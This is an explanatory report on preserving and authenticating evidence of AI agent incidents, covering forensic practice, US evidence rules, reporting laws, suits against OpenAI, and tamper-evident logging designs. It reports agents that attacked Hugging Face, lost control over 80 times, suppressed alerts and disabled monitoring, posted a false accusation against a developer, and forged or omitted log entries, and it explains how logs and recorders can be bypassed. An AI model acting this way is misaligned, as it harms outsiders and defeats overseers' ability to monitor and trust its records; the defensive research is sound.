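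## Preserving records and proving them authentic

Someone who has an old copy still has to convince other people that it is genuine. They may need to show where it came from, when they made it and that nobody has changed it since. Computer forensics has rules for this, and most of them also apply to an agent's public posts.

### What the forensic standards require

Investigators should first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. RFC 3227, guidelines the Internet Engineering Task Force issued in 2002, ranks sources in that order. Memory and running programs come before temporary files, which come before the disk, and backups come last. Under the guidelines, investigators should also collect evidence before analysing it and record how far each machine's clock is from UTC.

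The investigator then lists a hash of every copy to detect later changes. Anyone who altered a file could also replace its hash in the list, so the list has to leave the investigator's control early. The investigator can email it to a lawyer or get a trusted timestamp, which is a signed statement from an outside service that the list existed at a given time.

The chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard first published in 2012, also recommends that another competent person be able to repeat the work and get the same result. This is easy with a disk but often impossible with a web page, which may change within an hour. The best substitute is good notes and a copy made by a second person.

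In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, replaced its incident-handling guide with Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, which lists outcomes instead of steps. Under the new guide, investigators should record their own actions and preserve the integrity and origin of both those records and the data they collect.

The Berkeley Protocol fits public posts best. The UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley wrote it for people who investigate abuses through online material. For each item, the investigator saves its web address, the page's source code, an image of the full page, any embedded files and the surrounding context. They also save a hash and note who collected the item, when and from which machine.

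Notes should keep observations apart from interpretations, because interpretations often change. In the Cline case, RAPTOR labelled a wrong accusation "confirmed". Separate columns make this mistake less likely:

| Time (UTC) | What Ana saw or did | What it might mean |
|---|---|---|
| 14:22 | Opened the comment; it had an "edited" label and two versions | |
| 14:26 | Saved both versions; the second omits Ben's employer | The agent or its operator may have had second thoughts |
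| 16:02 | Emailed the list of hashes to a colleague | |

### The first hours after a harmful post

In an invented case, an unknown agent opens a pull request on Ana's library, and Ana closes it. At 14:05 UTC, the agent's account posts a comment that accuses Ben of stealing code and links to a blog post with a longer attack. Ana sees the comment at 14:20.

She should leave the thread alone at first, because a reply might prompt the agent to edit its comment. But if the comment contains malware, a working password or Ben's home address, she should take one quick copy and then delete the comment. Hiding it on GitHub isn't enough, because any reader can unfold a hidden comment.

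| Order | What to save | Why it can't wait | Date from outside Ana's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The comment and every version in its edit history | The author can erase old wording at any time | GitHub's times; notification emails |
| 2 | The blog post and the rest of the blog | The operator can rewrite or delete it without notice | Captures in two web archives |
| 3 | The pull request's conversation, commits and changed lines | Suspending the account can hide them all | A separate capture of each tab |
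| 4 | The account's public event feed | It holds at most 300 events, and a busy agent can push old ones out quickly | GitHub's time on each event |
| 5 | The organisation's audit log, if Ana has one | Entries for Git activity normally last seven days | GitHub's time on each entry |
| 6 | The repository and the agent's fork | The fork's owner can delete it | A visit by Software Heritage |
| 7 | Logs of automated tests | They last 90 days by default | GitHub's time on each run |

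Ana has to save the edit history herself, because web archives don't open the menu that contains it. She takes a screenshot of each version with the page's address visible. She also downloads the comment through GitHub's API, which returns the text, the exact times it was posted and last updated, and the account's numeric ID.

If the post contains private details about Ben, a public capture would publish them in a second place, so Ana should keep private copies and rely on a witness. Even if the post contains no such details, she should ask someone with no stake in the dispute to save the same pages on another computer. Ana has write access to the project, so an opponent could suggest that she edited the comment. A second copy from 14:40 would narrow the time in which she could have done it.

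`git clone --mirror` preserves more of the repository than an ordinary clone, which leaves out the references behind pull requests. A mirror still misses commits that a force push has replaced. Ana can find their hashes in the pull request's timeline and save each commit separately.

When she has finished collecting, Ana packs the repository into a single file, puts it with the others and runs one command:

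```
sha256sum * > ../manifest.txt
```

This writes a 64-character hash for each file into a list, which she emails to a colleague. The colleague's mail server records when the list arrived, so the files must have existed in that form by then. The hashes can't show that the files match what was on GitHub, so she also needs the captures and the second witness.

### Asking others to keep their records

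Ana can't access some of the most useful evidence. GitHub may still have deleted text, and it has records of the network addresses and access tokens used with the account. The company that provided the agent's model may have logs of each request, though perhaps for only a few weeks. The agent's operator has the transcript.

She should write to GitHub the same day, listing the address and number of each item. She should ask it to keep all versions of the comments, any record of deletions, replaced commits, and the account's login and token records, and to copy everything before it suspends the account. GitHub doesn't have to agree to a private request, but a US government agency seeking a court order can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90.

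If Ana can identify the operator, she should ask them for the transcript, all prompts, dated versions of any personality file, and the model and version used for each request. The operator should cut the agent's network access and revoke its credentials, but leave the machine running until someone has copied its memory and disk. Switching it off first could destroy anything the agent hadn't saved.

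On 3 August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in 14 other states asked OpenAI, in a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve eleven categories of material. These included everything about the intrusion and its discovery, the unreleased model, earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and staff concerns about safeguards. One category covered notes that an agent had apparently left for later versions of itself. The attorneys general warned of spoliation sanctions, which are penalties for losing or destroying evidence.

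The attorneys general had only public reporting to work from and couldn't know what records existed, so they asked for "all materials relating in any way" to each subject. The broad wording also protected them from a mistake in their own account, which gave the theft of an answer key as the motive. The transcripts later suggested that the agents were interested in how the benchmark was scored, and a request limited to attempts to steal answers could have missed records of that reasoning.

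But broad wording is less helpful to an engineer who has to decide which automatic deletions to stop first. The letter could also have named the items likely to be lost soonest, such as the agents' transcripts with their reasoning, copies of the package server, the times of individual actions and a working copy of the research model. Wijk and colleagues later had to work without the last two.

A preservation letter doesn't give its sender any documents. Alabama, one of the 15 states, also issued a subpoena three weeks later, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

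### Authentication in US courts

In a US federal court, the party that offers an exhibit has to authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. Ana could probably meet this standard for her screenshots by testifying that they show what she saw. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a platform's timestamps with evidence that the system that generated them produces accurate results.

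Since December 2017, two rules have allowed a written certificate to replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, so a qualified person at GitHub could certify how its servers date a comment. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, usually certified by showing that the copy's hash matches the original's. The other side must receive notice and can still object. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) notes that a certificate under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but doesn't assure reliability. GitHub could therefore certify that it had stored a commit faithfully even if the date inside the commit was false.

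A platform's certificate can't show who was using an account. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors offered Facebook chats with a certificate from the company. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Facebook could confirm only that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times. The court still accepted most of the chats because participants' testimony and other evidence tied the account to Browne. In an AI agent incident, a party may have to connect the account to a particular system and then the system to its operator.

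Appeals courts have differed over Wayback Machine captures, mainly over whether a witness must authenticate them. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a hacking case, the Second Circuit approved captures because the Internet Archive's office manager had explained how the archive worked and compared the exhibits with the archive's own copies. In 2009, the same court had upheld the exclusion of captures that came without such testimony.

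In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a case about an online auction, the trial judge accepted an archived page of auction terms without a witness by taking judicial notice, which means treating a fact as beyond reasonable dispute. The Fifth Circuit held that this was wrong because a private archive doesn't meet that standard. A year earlier, in the patent case *Valve v. Ironburg*, the Federal Circuit had cited with apparent approval trial courts that took judicial notice of archived pages. An investigator can't count on a court doing the same, so it is worth paying the small fee for the Internet Archive's standard affidavit.

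AI has made convincing forgeries easier to make, but the federal committee on evidence rules decided in May 2026 not to change Rule 901. Furman reports that only fifteen judges in a survey had dealt with a suspected deepfake. The committee is keeping a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve, which would cover text as well as images and video. A party alleging an AI forgery would first have to offer some evidence of one. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely genuine than not, and a witness's word wouldn't ordinarily be enough. If someone produced evidence that Ana's screenshots were fake, her dated hashes and the second person's copy would become much more important.

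### Hearsay, and statements that no person made

An authentic document can still be hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. Federal courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions. The outcome depends on what a party wants the record to prove:

| Record | What a party wants to prove | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's time on the comment | When the comment arrived | Not hearsay, because a machine recorded it |
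| The accusation against Ben | That the account published it | Not hearsay, because its truth isn't the point |
| An agent's "all tests pass" | That the tests passed | Probably not hearsay, but its reliability is open to attack |
| An operator's statement on a blog | What they told the agent | Usable against the operator; normally hearsay if the operator offers it |
| Ana's note from 14:22 | What she saw on the page | Hearsay, but an exception covers descriptions made during an event or immediately after |

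The third row is odd because the hearsay rule might exclude Ana's statement that the tests passed but not the same statement from the agent, even though agents' reports are often wrong. The rule applies only to statements by people. Furman's report explains that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process.

Commit dates are hard to classify for a similar reason. A date taken from a laptop's clock is a machine's output, but a date that someone typed is arguably a human statement, and the commit doesn't show which it is.

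### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Proposed Rule 707 deals with a different problem, AI output that works like an expert's opinion. An expert witness has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, but a party might avoid that test by offering an AI system's analysis without an expert. The version published for comment, reproduced in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's standards to such "machine-generated evidence", except for the output of basic scientific instruments.

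The advisory committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters disagreed about whether the problem already existed and whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert.

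On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance proposed Rule 707. It revised the text to cover "artificial intelligence" instead, require notice, and require an expert except in exceptional circumstances. The new version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away, or after May 2029.

The committee wanted technology experts to examine the draft at its next meeting. PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date* lists that meeting for 15 October in Boston. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

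If the rule ever takes effect, it will matter more for AI investigators' reports than for agents' posts. A RAPTOR report naming the attacker might be an expert opinion, whereas the comment about Ben is not. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider which records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output. RAPTOR's first Cline report would be weak on these points because its checks and stored events were incomplete.

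Critics also object to the older rule for machine records, Rule 901(b)(9). They say its requirement of an "accurate result" confuses authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a memo for the committee that warned against abolishing the rule, because courts might then have trouble authenticating simple machine output. GitHub's timestamps are simple machine output, so the rule seems worth keeping.

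### Laws that require logs and incident reports

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, must be able to record events automatically. Their providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

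The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is sensible for all agents, because a well-meant fix can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

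Different rules already apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their providers have had to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and a five-year minimum for keeping the related documents. It's less clear how far these provisions cover an unreleased model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

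California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so they add little to what outsiders can read.

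The enacted definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so a company could argue that it had no duty to report the intrusion.

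None of these laws would clearly have required the operator of MJ Rathbun to keep any records. The EU's duties for users of AI exclude personal, non-professional activity, and California's law applies to the companies that develop models. For a hobbyist's agent, the only surviving record may be a public copy that someone like Ana saved.

### The evidence in California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*. The suit doesn't rely on SB 53. California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and court orders on how OpenAI tests its models. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, notes that most other states' suits treat the incidents mainly as deception of ChatGPT's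 users, whereas this one treats the owners of the attacked systems and the wider public as victims. That makes records from those systems more relevant.

Much of the evidence in the opening pages of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* comes from OpenAI. The most important item in the complaint is OpenAI's admission to the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Rijo, the complaint puts the number OpenAI had publicly reported at 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public record was missing about two-thirds of these events.

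The admission is strong evidence that these events happened, because companies rarely exaggerate such numbers to a regulator, but it is weak evidence of how serious they were. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office's press release called them "cyber incidents". Rijo notes that the complaint describes only some of the 80 as attacks on outsiders, but a reader of the press release could easily assume that all of them were like the Hugging Face attack.

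The state also cites OpenAI's publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that one of these, from early October, disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, a missing alert is poor evidence that nothing happened, and even OpenAI's count of 80 could be too low.

According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face had informed it of the attack. That order is right, but Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI says its own staff made the connection.

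The state made its allegations "based on information and belief", the usual phrase for facts that a plaintiff doesn't know first-hand. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and that the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Outsiders can't judge who is right about the subpoenas without seeing OpenAI's replies.

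Four advocacy groups had filed a separate suit four days earlier against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, relying on less direct evidence. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports for several incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to Philadelphia's police. This is normal because a complaint only has to set out allegations. At trial, a news report would normally be hearsay if offered to prove what an agent did, whereas California could use OpenAI's admission against the company. Both suits are in state court, where California's evidence code applies instead of the federal rules, but the two treat hearsay and admissions in much the same way.

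If either case reaches discovery, the stage when each side can demand documents from the other, the plaintiffs can ask for the transcripts. If any were missing, the letter from the 15 states would help the plaintiffs, because OpenAI could hardly argue that it hadn't expected litigation after 3 August.

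## Cryptographic records of agent actions

Ana's emailed list of hashes would expose any change to her files after 16:02, but it contains nothing about what the agent did on its own machine. Similar techniques can protect a log while an agent is still working. Several groups have proposed ways to do this since late 2025, and the most important difference between the proposals is who writes the log entries.

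### How a log can expose changes

The simplest protection is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash that covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Suppose a log has five entries and someone edits the third. That changes h(3), which changes h(4) and then h(5). Anyone who wrote down h(5) beforehand can recompute the chain from the edited log and get a different result.

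If nobody outside kept h(5), the chain gives almost no protection against whoever runs the log. They can edit the third entry and instantly recompute the later hashes. They can also cut off the last two entries, because the first three still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a test that tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final event, because no later entry depends on it.

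A digital signature ties each log entry to a key, as it does for commits. Someone without the key can't rewrite the log and sign the result, but the key's holder still can.

An outside clock also limits the key's holder. A timestamp service receives h(5), adds the time and signs both, so the five entries must have existed by then. Anchoring, which means publishing h(5) somewhere the log's owner can't edit, has the same effect. Neither method sets an earliest date for the entries. An entry sets one if it contains a value that nobody could have known sooner, such as the newest hash from a public log. The hash of Ben's commit set an earliest date for the agent's commit in the same way.

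An anchor also exposes a fork, in which the log's owner shows one history to Ana and another to a court. Both histories can be valid chains. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only the version of their system with a public anchor detected the forks.

Hash chains are slow to check because proving that one entry belongs to a long log requires data for every later entry. A Merkle tree requires far less. For a log with four entries, the software hashes each entry, hashes the first two results together, does the same with the last two, and combines those two hashes into a single root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, its owner supplies the hash of the fourth entry and the combined hash of the first two. A checker can then calculate the root and compare it with the published one.

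Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For 80 million entries, with hashes of 32 bytes:

log₂(80,000,000) ≈ 26.3, so the proof needs about 27 hashes, or 27 × 32 = 864 bytes

Real proofs can be larger. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier paper's figure of 3 KB for a log of this size.

A transparency log is usually a public Merkle tree whose operator keeps publishing new roots. A proof can show that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. In some logs, independent witnesses also sign each root, which makes it harder for the operator to show different roots to different people. Certificate Transparency, the best-known example, covers billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, according to Zhang, so the method works on a large scale.

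### Who writes and signs the entries

Most of the proposals for agents produce receipts, which are signed statements that someone requested or carried out a particular action. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), the agent's own side creates the receipts. A wrapper intercepts each tool call, and a local service signs a receipt containing an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. Smaller models then compare the receipts with a written specification of what the agent may do.

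Gupta argues that an agent can't carry out an undetected operation because the service rejects any call without a receipt. That is true only while the agent has no other route out of the machine and can't reach the signing key. The published results are also inconsistent. The false alarm rate is under 7% in the text but 9% in the table. The improvement in detection time over ordinary log monitoring is 12.4% in the text, but the times in the table fall from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds, a 45% reduction.

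Zhang's system, PunkGo, is for people who run agents on their own computers. It runs as an ordinary program on top of the operating system, though Zhang calls it a kernel. The agent submits its actions to PunkGo, which records the agent, the type of action, the target, the time and the details, and can hold an action until a person approves it. But the agent runs commands outside PunkGo and then reports the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of this report but not whether it is true.

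PunkGo also doesn't record attempts it refuses for lack of permission. Zhang reasons that these attempts change nothing and that logging them could be optional. An investigator would want that logging switched on, because fifty attempts to write to a forbidden folder are good evidence of what an agent was trying to do.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's call, such as a code host or payment company, would sign a receipt for it. The receipt contains an identifier based on the agent's access token, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log. The agent holds none of the signing keys, so it can't forge a receipt even if it takes over the machine it runs on.

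The Agent Flight Recorder writes its records on the operator's side but relies on an external check. Each entry has eight fields: the proposed action, policy checks, human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent used, the versions of its code, and any delegation from another agent. After each batch of events, the recorder puts a 32-byte root on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend using a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. In other cases, a timestamp service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler.

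The records omit the model's reasoning by design, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. Records like these might have preserved the agents' commands during the attack on Hugging Face, but not the false belief about the scorer that explained them.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) distinguishes between records of decisions, instructions sent or received, executions, and observed effects, which people easily confuse. For example, a record that someone approved a deletion is not evidence that the files are gone. *AIREP* also defines three levels of assurance. At the lowest, a record's format and hash are consistent. At the middle level, the record is signed with a key that the checker already accepts. At the highest, an independent witness has also signed the latest hash in the chain.

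| Proposal | Who signs or vouches | What a reader has to trust | Measured cost | Main limits its author states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | A local service beside the agent | The service, its key and its machine | Under 6.5% extra running time | Long tasks need better rules for triggering extra checks |
| Zhang | A program on the user's computer | The program, the hardware and anyone with full control of the computer | Under 1.3 ms per action; about 400 actions per second | Records what agents claim; someone with full control can rebuild the log |
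| Figuera | The service that receives the action | The services' keys, and the honesty of at least one service | 0.45 ms to create a receipt, 0.28 ms to check it; 467 bytes | No receipt without a call; services can collude |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The operator's recorder, with a blockchain as anchor | The recorder, up to the moment of any break-in | 48 µs per event, against 20 µs for plain logging; 512 bytes | Misses actions that bypass the recorder |
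| Abak | Whoever makes the record, plus a witness at the top level | The keys and the witness | None reported | A key's holder can sign a false report |

These delays are short compared with the seconds a model often takes to answer, but the figures come from prototypes. Figuera used a mock log on a laptop, so the times exclude network delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues applied assumed prices to measurements from a test network, and estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30. The same anchors would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main chain. PunkGo's proofs are 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, but producing one takes 19 milliseconds, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because the program reloads the whole tree after each action.

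In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published SCITT, a general standard for registering signed statements from any signer. As *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service checks it against a policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. The receipt therefore proves that the statement was registered, unlike a Sello receipt, which is a service's statement about an action. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) points out that SCITT leaves the meaning of the statements to its users. In May 2026, Figuera found no SCITT working-group draft that covered agents' tool calls.

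The other system is Sigstore, a project for signing software, which runs a transparency log called Rekor. The first version of Sello uses Rekor, but Rekor may not be able to search by the identifier Sello relies on, so operators might need a separate index to find their own receipts.

### One comment, two receipts

At 14:05, the unknown agent's account accused Ben of stealing code. Suppose the agent had full control of its machine, including any keys stored there.

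In a self-signed scheme like Gupta's, the wrapper hashes the comment and GitHub's reply, and the local service signs a receipt. An agent with the signing key can sign a receipt for a polite comment it never posted, or leave the accusation out of the log. If the operator anchored the log at 14:00, the agent can't change the entries from before then, but the record after that is only as reliable as the agent. A self-signed receipt is most useful as evidence against the signer. If the log contains the accusation, the operator can hardly deny that their agent posted it.

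In a receiver-signed scheme, GitHub would check the agent's token, post the comment, and then sign a dated receipt containing the comment's hash and publish it in a transparency log. GitHub doesn't currently offer this for comments. The agent couldn't change the receipt or its date, and the log would record the time separately. The receipt would prove that someone with that token had sent GitHub a text with that hash. It wouldn't show which model wrote the text, on whose instruction, or whether Ben had stolen anything.

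The receipt also wouldn't help Ana much, because only the agent's operator can decrypt it. Sello protects operators from their own agents and hosting companies, but a stranger whom the agent has attacked can't read the receipt unless the operator cooperates. Even then, GitHub's signature covers the encrypted version, so the operator would have to show that the text they hand over is what the receipt contains. Receipts wouldn't have helped Scott Shambaugh either, because the operator of the agent that attacked him stayed anonymous. Figuera suggests that services could encrypt a second copy for a regulator, but hasn't built this.

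| If the agent controls its machine | Self-signed receipt | Receiver-signed receipt | GitHub's ordinary record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it invent a comment? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it change the time? | Yes, but not to before the last anchor | No | No |
| Can it remove the evidence? | Yes, if nobody else has a copy | No | It can delete the comment, but not other people's copies |
| Can Ana read the record? | Only if the operator shares it | Only if the operator shares it | Yes |
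| Who has to take part? | The operator | The operator and GitHub | GitHub |

The last two rows show why platform records have been so useful in real incidents. GitHub dates a comment whether or not the operator wants a record. But everyone has to trust GitHub, which doesn't sign its events and can delete what it stores. Signatures would stop GitHub from changing its records later and let other people prove what those records originally contained, though they wouldn't make the original records more accurate.

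GitHub could provide most of this benefit without help from operators. It could sign a hash of every public comment along with the time, and publish the signatures in a transparency log. Public comments don't need encryption, so Ana could check the record herself. If someone accused her of faking a screenshot, she could hash her saved text and compare it with GitHub's signed hash, even after the agent had deleted the comment.

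### False entries with valid signatures

A signature can be valid even when the entry it signs is false, and Abak says plainly that AIREP doesn't establish truth. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Hearsay* that an agent's scaffolding, also called its harness, can easily write false entries. They added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider and then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its checks in all 28 runs.

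An agent's record can be false without anyone intending it, and signing the record would only protect the faulty version from later changes. For example, the research agent SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, the program rejects them and prompts the model again, but it saves neither the model's message nor its own rejection. Logs from 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified program lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, yet each log looked complete.

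Dai and colleagues propose a second log that the harness can't write to. One part copies all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other records the programs that start and the files that change. Software then compares the two logs. Anything missing from the harness's log is an omission, and anything that appears only there is an invention or a rewrite. The researchers fixed the rules before a fresh set of runs, in which the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It produced no false reports of additions or rewrites in the 84 unaltered logs.

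They also tried to defeat their own method. In one test, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result also entered the log of model traffic. The other part of the second log recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. In another test, a model with access to the rules tried to add false entries. It succeeded all 35 times that it reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the same log. A one-line change to the rules then stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. These results are impressive, but no run lasted more than seven minutes, and agents in real incidents have worked for days.

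Whoever keeps the second log could also falsify it, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. This check works when the operator and the provider are different organisations, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. OpenAI was running its own models when they attacked Hugging Face, so it would have held both copies.

Reading a log carefully can't replace checking it against the second log. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of clean ones as altered, while a human panel flagged 37% and 10%. The odds of tampering rise about tenfold when the model flags a log, but fall only by about half when it doesn't.

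### Actions that never reach the log

Signatures and hashes protect the entries in a log, but they can't show that the log is complete, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose a company says that a person approves every email its agent sends, and the agent's log contains two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any check that uses only the log must give the same result for both. If the result is that the company's statement is true, it is wrong in the second case. The only safe conclusion is that the log can't establish whether the statement is true.

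Disproving such a statement is easier, because one unapproved email is enough. In one of Zhao's worked examples, the agent's chat window shows that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the separate server that issues approvals has no matching entry. That disproves the company's statement if the server's log is complete. In another, the company has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. Zhao leaves that email undecided, since an approval may still have existed.

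Zhao suggests solving this with a record from a gateway that every email has to pass through. Comparing that record with the agent's signed log would reveal a fourth email missing from the log. It might not reveal who sent the email, since a person could have used the same account.

Several designs try to make gaps in the record visible. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recorders outside the agents' control at five points, including tool calls and messages between agents. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that one is missing. Before the system starts work, its operator would also publish a signed list of the channels it records and those it knows it doesn't. Investigators could then distinguish evidence that nobody collected from evidence that has disappeared. HANSARD is only a design, so there are no measurements of how well it works.

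Numbering would also help with public records. If GitHub numbered the events in its public feed consecutively, anyone using GH Archive could count the missing events without collecting the originals from GitHub.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) takes a stricter approach, in which the system must store the evidence for an action before the action runs. It concludes that no executed action can lack evidence. That guarantee covers only actions that pass through the system's own gate, and operators can be wrong about which routes an agent has, as OpenAI was with its package server. An entry made beforehand also can't show whether the action succeeded, which is one reason to separate instructions from executions, as AIREP does.

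Figuera accepts that Sello can't detect an agent that avoids participating services. A later version could add regular "heartbeat" receipts from a few chosen services, so that missing receipts would be suspicious. But a dishonest hosting company could block the heartbeats, and an agent could keep them going while it acted elsewhere.

A search can omit receipts that are in the log. If a log operator returns only ten of twenty receipts, those ten still pass every check. Downloading the whole log can avoid this problem, as can having services register each receipt in several logs.

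### Stolen keys and private data

As with signed commits, someone who steals a signing key can create receipts that look genuine. To limit the damage, Sello rejects receipts that the transparency log accepted after the key was revoked and keeps earlier ones. A thief can't backdate the log's acceptance time, but forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

AIREP's rule is harsher than Sello's. Once a checker treats a key as revoked, every record signed with it falls to the lowest level of assurance, even records from long before the theft. This protects against forgeries but also weakens good evidence, and an operator could try to discredit a damaging log by reporting a key as stolen. Sello's rule seems better for investigations, if someone works out when the theft happened and treats later receipts with suspicion.

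Encryption hides the contents of a Sello receipt, but anyone can see which service signed it and which receipts share a token, so an observer could count how often a particular agent used a particular service. Encryption also means that if the operator loses the decryption key, nobody can read the old receipts.

The Agent Flight Recorder uses a different key for each event, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues admit that a court could demand the key for a whole batch instead.

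An append-only log also conflicts with people's legal right to have personal data deleted. Zhang suggests encrypting the data and destroying the key when someone is entitled to deletion, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues, but neither paper settles whether this would satisfy the law. If an operator destroys the key after an incident, investigators can still use the log to prove that something happened at 14:05, for example, but can no longer read what it was.

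### Who uses these systems?

Dai and colleagues used an AI model to check the source code of sixteen frameworks for running agents, including three consumer products. It found that none kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the framework. Three had append-only logs, one of them with a checksum, but the framework itself wrote these logs. The other thirteen had nothing comparable. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen of the frameworks and gave the remaining one partial credit. The audit doesn't show what AI companies do on their own servers.

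Figuera says that adoption of Sello in 2026 "is zero". Two related tools, Pipelock and Attested Intelligence, use a program between the agent and its tools to sign receipts, but the operator runs that program. Figuera's comparison table marks Signet, an open-source project, as lacking receiver signatures, but the text describes a version in which the tool server signs responses with its own key. If the text is right, at least one project already has receiver signing, and Sello is new in combining it with encryption and a public log.

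Abak doesn't claim any outside adoption for AIREP. One outside developer has written software that produces its records, and another has written software that checks them. They worked with different versions, so nobody has shown that independent programs can exchange AIREP records.

Standards are at an early stage too. An IETF working-group draft on agent identity would require tamper-evident audit records, according to Zhao, but a draft creates no legal duty. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites several other drafts, including a "Delegation Receipt Protocol". Anyone can submit a draft like these, so the number of them suggests interest in the idea but is weaker evidence that anyone uses it.

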